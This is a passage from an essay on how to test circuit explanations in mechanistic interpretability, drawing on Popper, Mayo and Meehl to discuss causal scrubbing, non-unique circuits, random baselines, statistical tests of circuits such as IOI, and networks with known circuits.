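where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. At a local maximum, no small edit improves the balance between fit and complexity.

The formula would penalise idle heads in a circuit. Naming one of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads takes $\log_2 144$, or about 7.2 bits. If complexity is in bits and logarithms are to base 2, an extra head must make the data at least 144 times as probable to offset that penalty. A head with no effect can never do that, though a head with a slight effect could over enough prompts. Published circuits rarely assign probabilities to data, so the formula is more a guide than a working test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the idea to criticise sparse autoencoders, because some of the features these learn hardly affect the studied model's output and so act as free parameters in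 the explanation.

Because the formula is local, we cannot always use it to choose between rivals. Two quite different explanations may each be better than all their small variants, and then both are hard to vary.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at an AI safety organisation, describes a way to derive a test from the hypothesis itself. If a hypothesis implies that some difference between two inputs doesn't matter to a part of the network, an experimenter should be able to swap that part's activations between the two inputs without harming the behaviour. The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows:

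1. Write the hypothesis as a graph of simple quantities, such as "the text starts with an open bracket", and match each quantity to a part of the network. The hypothesis treats all unmatched parts as irrelevant.
2. Choose an input at random and work back from the output. For each matched part, draw another input on which its quantity has the same value, and take the activation from there. Apply the same rule to the parts that feed into it.
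3. For each unmatched part, take the activation from an input drawn without any such condition.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the network's average performance with its normal performance.

A small example, adapted from Redwood Research, shows what the procedure can detect. Suppose a network receives three whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7, and must determine whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. Part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and the network outputs yes if either check succeeds. Part C processes the third number and has no effect on the output.

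The correct hypothesis describes A and B this way. On the input (5, 6, 7), it allows A's activation to come from (7, 0, 4), because 5 and 7 are both greater than 3. It also allows B's activation to come from (1, 4, 2). Both checks still succeed, so the answer stays correct.

Now suppose a researcher wrongly thinks B checks whether the second number is greater than 5. On the input (2, 4, 7), this hypothesis allows B's activation to be replaced with the one from (6, 1, 3), since neither 4 nor 1 is greater than 5. But B responds to numbers above 3, so the swap changes its output from yes to no, and the network gives the wrong answer. Averaged over all inputs, B's swapped output is wrong a third of the time. This changes the network's answer only when the first number is 3 or less, so one answer in six is wrong.

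| Hypothesis | Correct answers after scrubbing |
|---|---|
| The answer depends only on the first two numbers | 100% |
| A checks whether the first number is above 3, B whether the second is | 100% |
| A as above, but B checks whether the second number is above 5 | 83% |
| A as above, but B is irrelevant | 75% |

The last hypothesis does no better than always answering yes, which would also be right 75% of the time. The false hypothesis about B still scores 83%, so a high score can't be interpreted without a comparison.

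The vaguest hypothesis scores as well as the correct one because it allows very few swaps. It lets only the third number vary, so it would score 100% whatever the network did with the first two. The hypothesis that "the answer depends on the whole input" would allow no swaps, so it could not fail. More generally, causal scrubbing tests whether the features a hypothesis treats as irrelevant are in fact irrelevant. B only registers whether the second number is above 3, but the claim that B stores its exact value would also score 100%, because the algorithm would swap only between inputs with the same second number.

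Redwood Research found the same pattern in a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. On their scale, 100% is the normal loss and 0% is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers. The hypothesis that three heads pass the results of particular checks to the output recovered 93% of performance. Adding an account of how two of these heads get their information lowered this to 88%, adding one for the third head instead lowered it to 84%, and adding both lowered it to 72%. Choosing by score alone would therefore favor the hypothesis that claims the least. The researchers concluded that their detailed account was wrong in some subtle ways, which they could not have learned by testing only the vaguer one.

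Another experiment tested a hypothesis about induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by predicting B after "AB … A". The first version recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer model. After several edits it recovered 86%, but those edits mostly allowed information to flow along extra routes, so the score rose partly because the hypothesis described the model better and partly because it ruled out less.

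Redwood Research also report several limits. The algorithm can swap activations only between inputs with exactly equal values, which suits yes-or-no properties better than continuous ones. It can use only the inputs in its dataset, and a very specific property may occur in just one of them. If two properties always occur together in the data, it cannot determine which one a component detects.

False hypotheses can also pass causal scrubbing. If a network contains parts that suppress a rule of thumb, leaving them out of a hypothesis may make the rule seem to explain more of the performance than it does, which can hide the omission of other important parts. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tested the method on artificial graphs with known workings and found false hypotheses that passed because scrubbing improved performance on some inputs and worsened it on others. Chan and colleagues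 suggest letting an opponent add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would change the score most.

A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends treating the scrubbed score as a prediction computed from the hypothesis. Quicksort and mergesort, two ways of sorting a list, always give the same output, so a graph with a single node for "sort the list" fits both. A graph that breaks quicksort into its steps distinguishes them, because it predicts that the network will still work after swaps of activations that would break mergesort.

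### Many circuits for one behaviour

Rival explanations of this sort are easy to find in small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to try every possible circuit.

They first ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five circuits reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate consistent with its inputs. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. If activations above 0.5 count as "true", the neuron computes OR, but if only those above 1.5 do, it computes AND. The circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

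They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might implement it. One candidate algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true. The other checks for "A but not B" or "B but not A". To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network, then measured how often the two outputs agreed. They found 159 matches with perfect agreement, including some for each algorithm.

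As the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once left fewer explanations, but still more than one. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

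The totals probably exaggerate the number of serious rivals. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way but propose different algorithms or place the algorithm in different parts of the network. Two circuits may therefore count as rivals even if they differ by a single connection. For language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) separates small differences from large ones by measuring overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. A task has strongly non-unique circuits if two of them reproduce the model's performance but overlap very little.

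The two XOR algorithms use different intermediate steps, so overlap does not explain them away. Researchers have also published conflicting algorithms for the same networks trained on group operations, so such cases are not limited to exhaustive searches. It is still unclear how common the problem is in large language models, where nobody can enumerate all the circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from these models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why it would.

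### Shared successes and crucial tests

A result that two incompatible hypotheses both predict cannot favour either of them. Suppose that $h_1$ and $h_2$, each together with background knowledge $b$, imply the result $e$. Then $p(e,h_1b)$ and $p(e,h_2b)$ are both 1. Neither hypothesis made the result more likely than the other did, so by Bayes' rule their relative probability stays the same:

$$\frac{p(h_1,eb)}{p(h_2,eb)} = \frac{p(h_1,b)}{p(h_2,b)}$$

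When several hypotheses correctly predict the same result, Popper's measure $C$ may still rank them, as with Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories, but only by how improbable each was before the test. The result counts against hypotheses that predicted something different, so it can shorten the list of candidates without distinguishing between those that remain.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network with one input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Running A alone, B alone, or both together reproduces the network's output. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. Changing one part at a time separates the candidates. In the table, each circuit's prediction assumes that any part outside the circuit is fixed at 0.

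| Intervention | Output of the network | Predicted by A alone | Predicted by B alone | Predicted by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set A to 0 | $X$ | 0 | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | $X$ | $X$ | 0 | $X$ |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 | 1 |

Only the pair predicts every row correctly, so the preference for smaller circuits had ruled out the best description. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test when they knocked out the Name Movers. The model should fail at the task if the circuit has no backups, and mostly still perform it if it does.

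A crucial test is an experiment for which two hypotheses predict clearly different results. Researchers need to work out both predictions in advance, and the difference between them has to be larger than the noise. Both predictions should rest on the same assumptions about what the intervention does, so that a failed prediction is hard to blame on the method. Even then, the test can only count against the hypothesis whose prediction fails, and the other may still turn out to be worse than a rival that nobody has thought of.

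The test that both XOR algorithms passed was not crucial in this sense, because it changed only the activations that each algorithm's own map assigned to its steps. Neither algorithm was tested on changes to the other's activations. Often an algorithm implies no prediction about such changes, because its map may assign no meaning to many activations. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify any omissions. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) likewise recommends hypotheses about every component of a proposed mechanism. Both proposals would give explanations more content, and so more points on which their predictions could differ.

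### Different levels of description

Several circuits might instead be acceptable descriptions of the same behaviour at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and the physical process that carries out the algorithm. A list of attention heads, a circuit of finer-grained features and the phrase "detect, inhibit and copy" could all be accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to steer a model may need less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

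Uniqueness may not matter in practice. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network. They also point out that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results.

This reply works for descriptions that predict the same result for every experiment. It doesn't reconcile the two XOR algorithms if each is said to be the network's only method, because they concern the same behaviour at the same level of detail. The comparison with mechanics is also weaker than it looks because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, researchers can change any activation in a network to any value and repeat the experiment exactly. Two accounts of the network's internal steps will therefore usually predict different results for some feasible intervention,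 and if they do, they are rivals. If the network runs both algorithms in parallel, each account correctly describes one mechanism, and its only error is the claim that there is no other.

### What papers claim and what their evidence identifies

Papers often do not distinguish between showing that a circuit works and showing that it is the only one that does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined how a sample of ten papers connected test scores to causal claims. They use "validation" for measurements such as faithfulness, and "identification" for the reasons a measurement points to one mechanism rather than another. Five of the papers offered validation scores as causal support without stating the assumptions this requires, and three did so with some caveats. The other two kept validation and identification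 separate, and both were mainly about flaws in existing methods. None of the ten had a section stating its identification assumptions.

Two coders then assessed 30 papers and found the same substitution in 19 to 26 of them, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements. These counts are rough because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details. The coders reported no dedicated section in any of the 30, but they could not have seen one without reading the full papers.

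Lin and Liu's verdict on the IOI study also seems too harsh. They credit it with no test of falsifiability, although its greedy search was one, and they describe it as patching 10 heads, when the circuit has 26. Their proposal is more useful than their audit. For the IOI circuit, they would have the researchers state their assumptions that the circuit includes every route by which the model performs the task, that patching does not activate unused routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. For each assumption, the researchers would then report a test of it, show how their conclusions depend on it, or name a result that would count against it. The greedy search already tested the first assumption, and the circuit did badly.

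Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give a more exact way to state a claim. Researchers should specify the quantity they want to know (the estimand), the interventions that would reveal it, and the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses they cannot tell apart with the available evidence. Patching can show that a sufficient circuit exists. To call that circuit "the mechanism", researchers would have to rule out the alternatives within a defined class or add constraints that leave only one.

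In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues examined how often wording goes further than evidence. They sorted methods and claims into three levels: correlations, effects of interventions, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case or about a unique mechanism. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest a higher level than the method supports. That share fell to 47% when the researchers excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Language models did most of the classification, and when the main model repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the share was 41.9%. The researchers stress that these figures concern wording and do not show that the findings are wrong.

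If "the circuit" means the only one, the claim rules out a great deal, because a single faithful circuit elsewhere in the network would refute it. Méloux and colleagues' searches refute such claims for their small networks. Claiming only "a circuit" is safer but rules out much less. An equivalence class makes the difference explicit by listing the rivals that the evidence has not ruled out. For the IOI task, if the only evidence is the average logit difference under mean ablation, the class contains every set of heads with a similar score, including the naive circuit of 13 heads.

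## How easily an intervention test could have been failed

A circuit's score on an intervention test doesn't show how likely that score was to begin with. Wang and colleagues' finding that 26 heads recover 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference counts for very little if most sets of 26 heads would do the same, and for much more if hardly any others would. Popper and Deborah Mayo both call a test severe when the hypothesis was unlikely to pass it, but they work out that probability under different assumptions.

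### Popper's severity and Mayo's

Popper uses $p(e,b)$, the probability of the result given only background knowledge, which leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. Mayo instead supposes that the hypothesis is false. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, give two conditions for a hypothesis $H$ to pass a severe test:

- The data agree with $H$.
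- If $H$ were false, the test would very probably have produced data that agree with $H$ less well.

Their example is a student who gets a high score on a difficult exam. The score is good evidence that she has mastered the material if a student who hadn't would very rarely do as well. Severity in this sense depends on the test, the result and the claim together. The same ablation can therefore severely test the claim that certain heads matter without testing the claim that they copy names.

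Severity also differs from power, a test's chance of rejecting a false hypothesis, as The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* notes in its review of Mayo's book of the same name. The pass mark fixes the power in advance, while severity depends on the result. If the pass mark is 80%, a circuit that scores 95% has passed more severely than one that scores 81%, because fewer wrong circuits would have scored that high.

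A rule of probability connects the two definitions. Writing $\bar h$ for the statement that $h$ is false,

$$p(e,b) = p(h,b)\,p(e,hb) + p(\bar h,b)\,p(e,\bar h b)$$

Popper's severity depends on the left-hand side and Mayo's, roughly, on the last factor. The two are nearly equal if $h$ was very improbable before the test, but they differ when investigators already believe $h$. Suppose they give it a probability of 0.9, a true hypothesis always passes, and a false one passes 5% of the time. Then $p(e,b)$ is 0.905, and Popper's measure $C$ is only about 0.09 because a pass was already expected. By Mayo's criterion the test was severe, because a false hypothesis would have failed it 95% of the time. This disagreement will seldom affect new circuit hypotheses, which mostly start out improbable because there are so many possible sets of heads.

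A more practical difficulty is that $H$ can be false in many ways. Mayo and Spanos concentrate on statistical hypotheses, which can be false by a stated amount. A circuit hypothesis can be false because the heads are irrelevant, or because they matter but do something other than what the hypothesis claims. A test may detect one of these errors nearly every time and never detect the other, so anyone who calls a test severe has to name the error it would have detected.

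Mayo and Popper also disagree about what can be inferred when a hypothesis passes a test. For Popper, corroboration only reports past performance and gives no warrant for relying on the hypothesis. Mayo and Spanos think that passing a severe test does warrant inferring the hypothesis, and they accept that this requires the kind of inductive justification Popper rejected. They agree with him that, at a minimum, a hypothesis has not passed a severe test if investigators did little or nothing that would have refuted it (Mayo, 2019, *Severe Testing*).

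A more extreme intervention is not always a more severe test. *Poking and Editing the Circuits* compared candidate subcircuits of a small network by forcing one of the network's nodes to values far outside its normal range. Most candidates tracked the full network's output, probably because the network's activation function is flat at extreme values, so the subcircuits produced the same output whether or not they were correct.

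### Predicting a direction and predicting a size

Paul Meehl's *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) describes a related problem in psychology, where theories usually predict only that one group will score higher than another. Two groups of people are almost never exactly equal on anything. In data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, Meehl and David Lykken found statistically significant relationships in 91% of the pairs formed from 45 variables, including birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. A large enough study will therefore find some difference, and a theory with no merit has about an even chance of predicting its direction.

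Physical theories typically predict a number. More precise instruments narrow the range of measurements that agree with that number, so the theory becomes easier to refute. In psychology, greater precision has the opposite effect, because it raises a worthless theory's chance of a significant result in the predicted direction from a small probability to nearly one half.

The prediction that ablating a head will lower the score specifies only the direction of the change. Heads all write to the same residual stream, so ablating almost any of them will move the logit difference a little, and with enough prompts even a tiny change is statistically significant. If the network already performs the task well, the change will probably be a drop, since most damage makes performance worse. Meehl also warns against treating a small p-value as equally strong support for the theory. The p-value may show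 that the head has some effect, which is a much weaker conclusion than the circuit hypothesis.

Predictions about the direction of an effect sometimes fail. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) proposes circuits by grouping heads that tend to be active together, then compares ablating each group with ablating random heads. For one group in the OLMoE model, the result differed from random ablation by 5.6 standard deviations in one comparison and 12.9 in another, both in the wrong direction, so the group would have passed a test that required only a significant effect.

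Predicting the size of an effect is riskier. Suppose background knowledge gives no reason to expect any particular drop in the IOI logit difference between 0 and 3.56. A hypothesis that predicts the drop to within 0.18 either way then has about a 10% chance of being right by luck. Halving this margin halves that chance, provided the measurement is precise enough.

A predicted pattern can be risky even without exact sizes. When Wang and colleagues inverted the S-Inhibition Heads' signals, their algorithm implied that the model would favor the wrong name but not by how much, so the experiment tested the direction of the effect but not its size.

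Some researchers now set numerical thresholds before their analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) credits this practice with three of its most useful results, because nobody could redescribe a missed threshold as a weaker success. One of these results was that attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, gave estimates that correlated negatively with the measured effects near the end of training. But a threshold resembles the numerical predictions Meehl admired in physics only if the hypothesis itself implies the number. How risky it is to predict "at least 80%" depends on how hard it is for a wrong circuit to reach 80%.

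### A calculation for one circuit

Let $h$ be the hypothesis that 26 named heads perform the IOI task by a stated algorithm, and let $e$ be the result that they recover at least 80% of the logit difference. Suppose that background knowledge gives $h$ a probability of 0.01 and that a true hypothesis always passes, so that $p(e,hb) = 1$. The probability that $e$ and $h$ are both true is then also 0.01, and Popper's formula becomes

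$$C = \frac{1 - p(e,b)}{1 - 0.01 + p(e,b)}$$

If a passing score had a probability of 0.9 anyway, $C = 0.1/1.89$, or about 0.05. If the probability was 0.02, $C = 0.98/1.01$, or about 0.97. The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule to the same numbers.

| Prior chance of the result, $p(e,b)$ | An example | $C$ | Probability of $h$ after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Most circuits would pass | 0.05 | 0.01 |
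| 0.5 | A correct guess of direction | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | A correct size, within a narrow band | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | Almost nothing else would pass | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Even in the last row, a hypothesis that passes the test has only a 50% chance of being true. The overall chance of passing is 0.02, of which 0.01 comes from cases where the hypothesis is true and 0.01 from cases where it is false.

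It is hard to find $p(e,b)$ for a real test. In principle, it is the average of the pass rates under every possible account of the network, weighted by how probable each account is, but nobody can list all those accounts. An experimenter can instead pick one rival account, generate circuits that would fit it, and count how many pass.

If none of 100 random sets of 26 heads reaches 80%, the true pass rate for such sets is very probably below 3%. If the only rival to $h$ were that any 26 heads would do, a pass rate of 3% would make $p(e,b)$ about 0.04 and $C$ about 0.93. But another rival is that the same 26 heads perform the task by a different algorithm. They would then pass every time, because the faithfulness score does not depend on the algorithm. If this rival has a probability of 0.5 given background knowledge, $p(e,b)$ rises to about 0.52 and $C$ falls to 0.31, although the results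 for the random circuits are unchanged.

### Random circuits and cheap heuristics

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends comparing a circuit with random components of matched size, both when ablating it and when running it alone. A checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) also includes such baselines. They are useful partly because chance performance is not always zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that random circuits scored between 0.1 and 0.2 on two multiple-choice benchmarks.

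Discovered circuits often beat random ones by a wide margin. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four language models. At the size where each circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, it beat random circuits by 85.6 to 93.5 percentage points, so the random circuits recovered almost nothing.

Such a margin rules out the possibility that any connections would do, but it doesn't single out one circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five models, varying how common the prompt tokens were and repeating each search three times. The circuits differed in their connections but appeared to perform the same computation. For instance, connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones. The researchers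 concluded that the search was sampling from a class of interchangeable circuits.

The random circuits should also resemble the proposed one in ways that aren't being tested. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) tests methods that select parts of a model to edit so that it refuses harmful requests. Its random control changes the same number of parts in each layer as the method under test. Without that match, a method could beat the control just by choosing the right layers.

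Components chosen by a simple heuristic, such as the largest weights or the strongest activations, make a stronger comparison than random sets, because a component that is active during a task has some chance of contributing to it. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) selected equal numbers of transcoder features by activation size and by several attribution methods, which estimate each feature's effect on the output. Activation size did consistently worse than the main family of attribution methods, so their advantage doesn't come only from picking strongly active features. One simpler attribution method did no better than random selection beyond about 200 features. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit with built-in random and weight-size baselines, also reports a case in which selecting components from a circuit was no better than selecting them at random.

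*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of whether models' explanations of themselves reflect their internal states, uses a stricter control than a random direction. A direction in activation space that has been fitted to a variable can easily outperform a random one, which hasn't been fitted to anything. The paper therefore produces its control with the same fitting procedure but removes the variable's identity, so the control has every advantage of the real direction except the one the hypothesis is about. A related control applies the whole method to a randomly initialised network.

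### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi and colleagues turned several of these comparisons into formal tests. Each test has a null hypothesis, a statement that the researchers reject only if the data would be very improbable if it were true. Their circuits are sets of connections between components, called edges, so two circuits with the same heads can still differ.

| Test | Null hypothesis | A circuit passes if the null is |
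|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on about half of prompts (40% to 60%) | retained |
| Independence | With the circuit knocked out, what remains has scores unrelated to the full model's | retained |
| Minimality | Removing an edge of the circuit matters more than removing at least 90% of randomly added edges | retained for every edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time | rejected |
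| Partial necessity | Knocking the circuit out does more damage than knocking out a random one at most 90% of the time | rejected |

To test minimality, Shi and colleagues had to know how much an unnecessary edge matters. They added random paths to the circuit, assumed that the paths were useless, and measured the effect of removing their edges. To test sufficiency and partial necessity, they drew 100 random circuits, so a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them at a significance level of 5%.

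They tested six circuits. Two belong to networks built with Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights, so their true circuits are known. One of these networks reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are "x". The other four circuits, which researchers had discovered in trained models, were IOI, induction, Python docstring completion, and "greater-than", in which GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

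| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, both networks | Pass by design | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (outscored the model on 3% of inputs) | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |

Shi and colleagues report in their main results that the docstring circuit is minimal, but in their appendix they report that only the induction and Tracr circuits passed the minimality test, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges could be distinguished from the random ones. They could not run the equivalence test on the Tracr circuits, because those circuits' outputs are identical to the full networks' and so never higher or lower.

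The IOI circuit's failure on equivalence was predictable from its faithfulness result, since a circuit that recovers 87% of a model's score will trail the model on most prompts. The test also measures only how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much, so a circuit that was always slightly worse would fail while an erratic one could pass. The IOI circuit's failure on minimality is more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness.

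Successes on the first three tests are harder to interpret, because a circuit passes when the data are too weak to reject the null. A small or noisy sample makes that more likely, which is Meehl's problem in reverse. By Mayo's criterion, the induction circuit's success on independence counts only if the test would probably have rejected a circuit that omitted part of the mechanism. Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often their tests miss such faults, and their induction dataset had only 40 sequences.

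All four discovered circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Knocking out any of the four did more damage than knocking out a random circuit drawn from the rest of the model. But when the ablation used activations from altered prompts, knocking out the IOI or greater-than circuit also did more damage than knocking out the entire model. The damage evidently reflects more than how much of the mechanism is missing, and Shi and colleagues conclude that this measure is not enough to judge a circuit by.

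### Worst inputs and matched negatives

An average can hide prompts on which a circuit fails completely. A circuit that recovers 100% on nine prompts in ten and 0% on the tenth still averages 90%. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) therefore looked for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts, which supplied the replacement activations. For each of the million pairs, they measured the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's, which is zero when the two are identical.

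| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The worst result in a sample tends to get worse as the sample grows, so it doesn't refute much on its own. Percentiles are more stable. The researchers calculate that 1,282 independent samples are enough for the sample's 96th percentile to have a 95% chance of being at or above the true 95th percentile.

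The worst cases for the IOI circuit often involved someone giving a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, a hypothesis that would need its own test. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same corrupted prompt, which pushed the circuit towards a parameter name that did not occur in the original. The greater-than circuit did best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. Its largest errors came, as one would expect, when a late year left few valid answers and the corrupted prompt allowed nearly all of them.

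This test was also stricter than the circuits' original tests. The corrupted prompts could change the object and the place as well as the names, so some of the divergence may come from a swapped object rather than a missing component. And because KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, a circuit can score badly while still ranking "Mary" above "John", which is all the IOI hypothesis was originally about.

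Good scores on the target task also leave open whether an intervention is specific to it. If ablating a circuit damages everything the model does, the drop on the task supports the rival hypothesis that the ablation simply broke the model. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes a set of "mechanistic unit tests" for this problem, named after the small checks programmers run on each part of a program. A proposed mechanism should meet four requirements:

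- It still works after nuisance rewrites, which change the wording but not the answer.
- It fails on matched negatives, which resemble the task's prompts but should not call on the mechanism.
- Intervening on it does little off-target damage to other behaviour.
- It outperforms cheap baselines of the same size.

For IOI, a matched negative might be "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", which repeats no name. The proposal also includes plotting target effect against off-target damage as the intervention gets stronger, to distinguish a narrow mechanism from a broad one with the same effect on the task. In a small pilot on distilgpt2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, testing only the target task missed failures involving particular words and negation.

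Passing several weak tests does not make up for the lack of a specific one. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examines heads that matter to a behaviour, whose activations reveal the relevant information, and whose ablation can be reversed. It argues that these heads should not be assigned a meaningful role until they pass matched interventions that test that role.

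### Testing the tests on known networks

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* recommends that researchers apply Mayo's criterion to their methods by asking how likely a method is to reveal the error when a proposed mechanism is absent. One way to find out is to try the method on a system whose design is known. *InterpBench* (2024) likewise holds that a procedure for checking circuits is valid only if it can distinguish true circuits from false ones. Nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary language models, so researchers have to build networks whose circuits are known.

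Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to build a network with a known circuit. Compilers such as Tracr write a known program directly into a network's weights. Researchers can also train a network while swapping its internal activations between inputs, and penalise it when the output differs from what the intended program would give. InterpBench uses this kind of training to produce networks with the same circuits as Tracr's but with weights and activations closer to those of naturally trained models.

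Shi and colleagues' results on the two Tracr networks show that a true circuit can pass their tests. Finding out whether a test also rejects false circuits requires trying it on some. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, did this with ten InterpBench networks and four published circuits from trained models. They replaced some of each circuit's parts, keeping its size the same, and compared the circuits in pairs. In each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score also gave the full model's answers more often on new prompts.

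How often faithfulness ranked circuits wrongly depended heavily on the kind of ablation. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the worse of two edited circuits got the better faithfulness score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. With zero ablation, this happened in about 70% of pairs on two of the InterpBench tasks, which is worse than chance. On one of those tasks, the worse circuit also got the better score under zero ablation in 71.7% of comparisons between the known mechanism and an edited version. In these cases, the worse circuit matched the model's answers less often than the better one, by an average of 61 percentage points. A good score under zero ablation would therefore have been almost no evidence for a circuit on that task.

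Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to the replaced signals, which change the inputs of the parts that remain. They selected 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the original signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, although the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair. Their standard of comparison was how often a circuit gives the model's answers, measured with replacement activations from other prompts. That choice may make that kind of ablation look better than it is, and two circuits can give the same answers by different mechanisms.

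*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to provide a benchmark for testing claims about roles, with 84 circuits and 163 labelled components. An AI agent receives a circuit and explains what each component does, and researchers can compare its answer with the program used to make the network.

Networks with known mechanisms can also show whether a negative result is informative. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that their models process rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. To check that their method could detect such a difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule. The method detected the difference in these models. They also calculated that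 their main test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of between 1.3 and 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

A test that works on constructed networks may still work less well on natural ones. Geng and colleagues compared circuits found by four automated search methods. The worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 8.7% of pairs from the constructed InterpBench networks and 18.0% of pairs from the trained language models, even when the replacement activations came from other prompts. With zero ablation, the figures were 28.9% and 41.2%.

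## Tests that a circuit was selected to pass

Even if nearly every circuit would fail a test, a circuit that researchers chose because it did well on it can have little risk of failing. Comparisons with random circuits estimate how often an arbitrary circuit would pass, but a published circuit is usually the best one found in a search.

Suppose a wrong circuit has a 0.1% chance of reaching the required score on a given set of prompts, and a search tries 5,000 wrong circuits whose scores are independent. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.999^{5000}$, or about 99.3%. Researchers who then select the highest-scoring circuit and report its score on the same prompts will almost certainly report a pass, even if the search never tried a correct circuit.

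### Use-novel evidence

In the 1970s, several philosophers influenced by Popper tried to specify which evidence escapes this problem. Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it was not among the problems that shaped the hypothesis. John Worrall developed this into the requirement that scientists must not have used the fact to construct the hypothesis. Philosophers now call evidence that meets this requirement use-novel. Picking one hypothesis out of many because it fits the evidence also counts as using that evidence.

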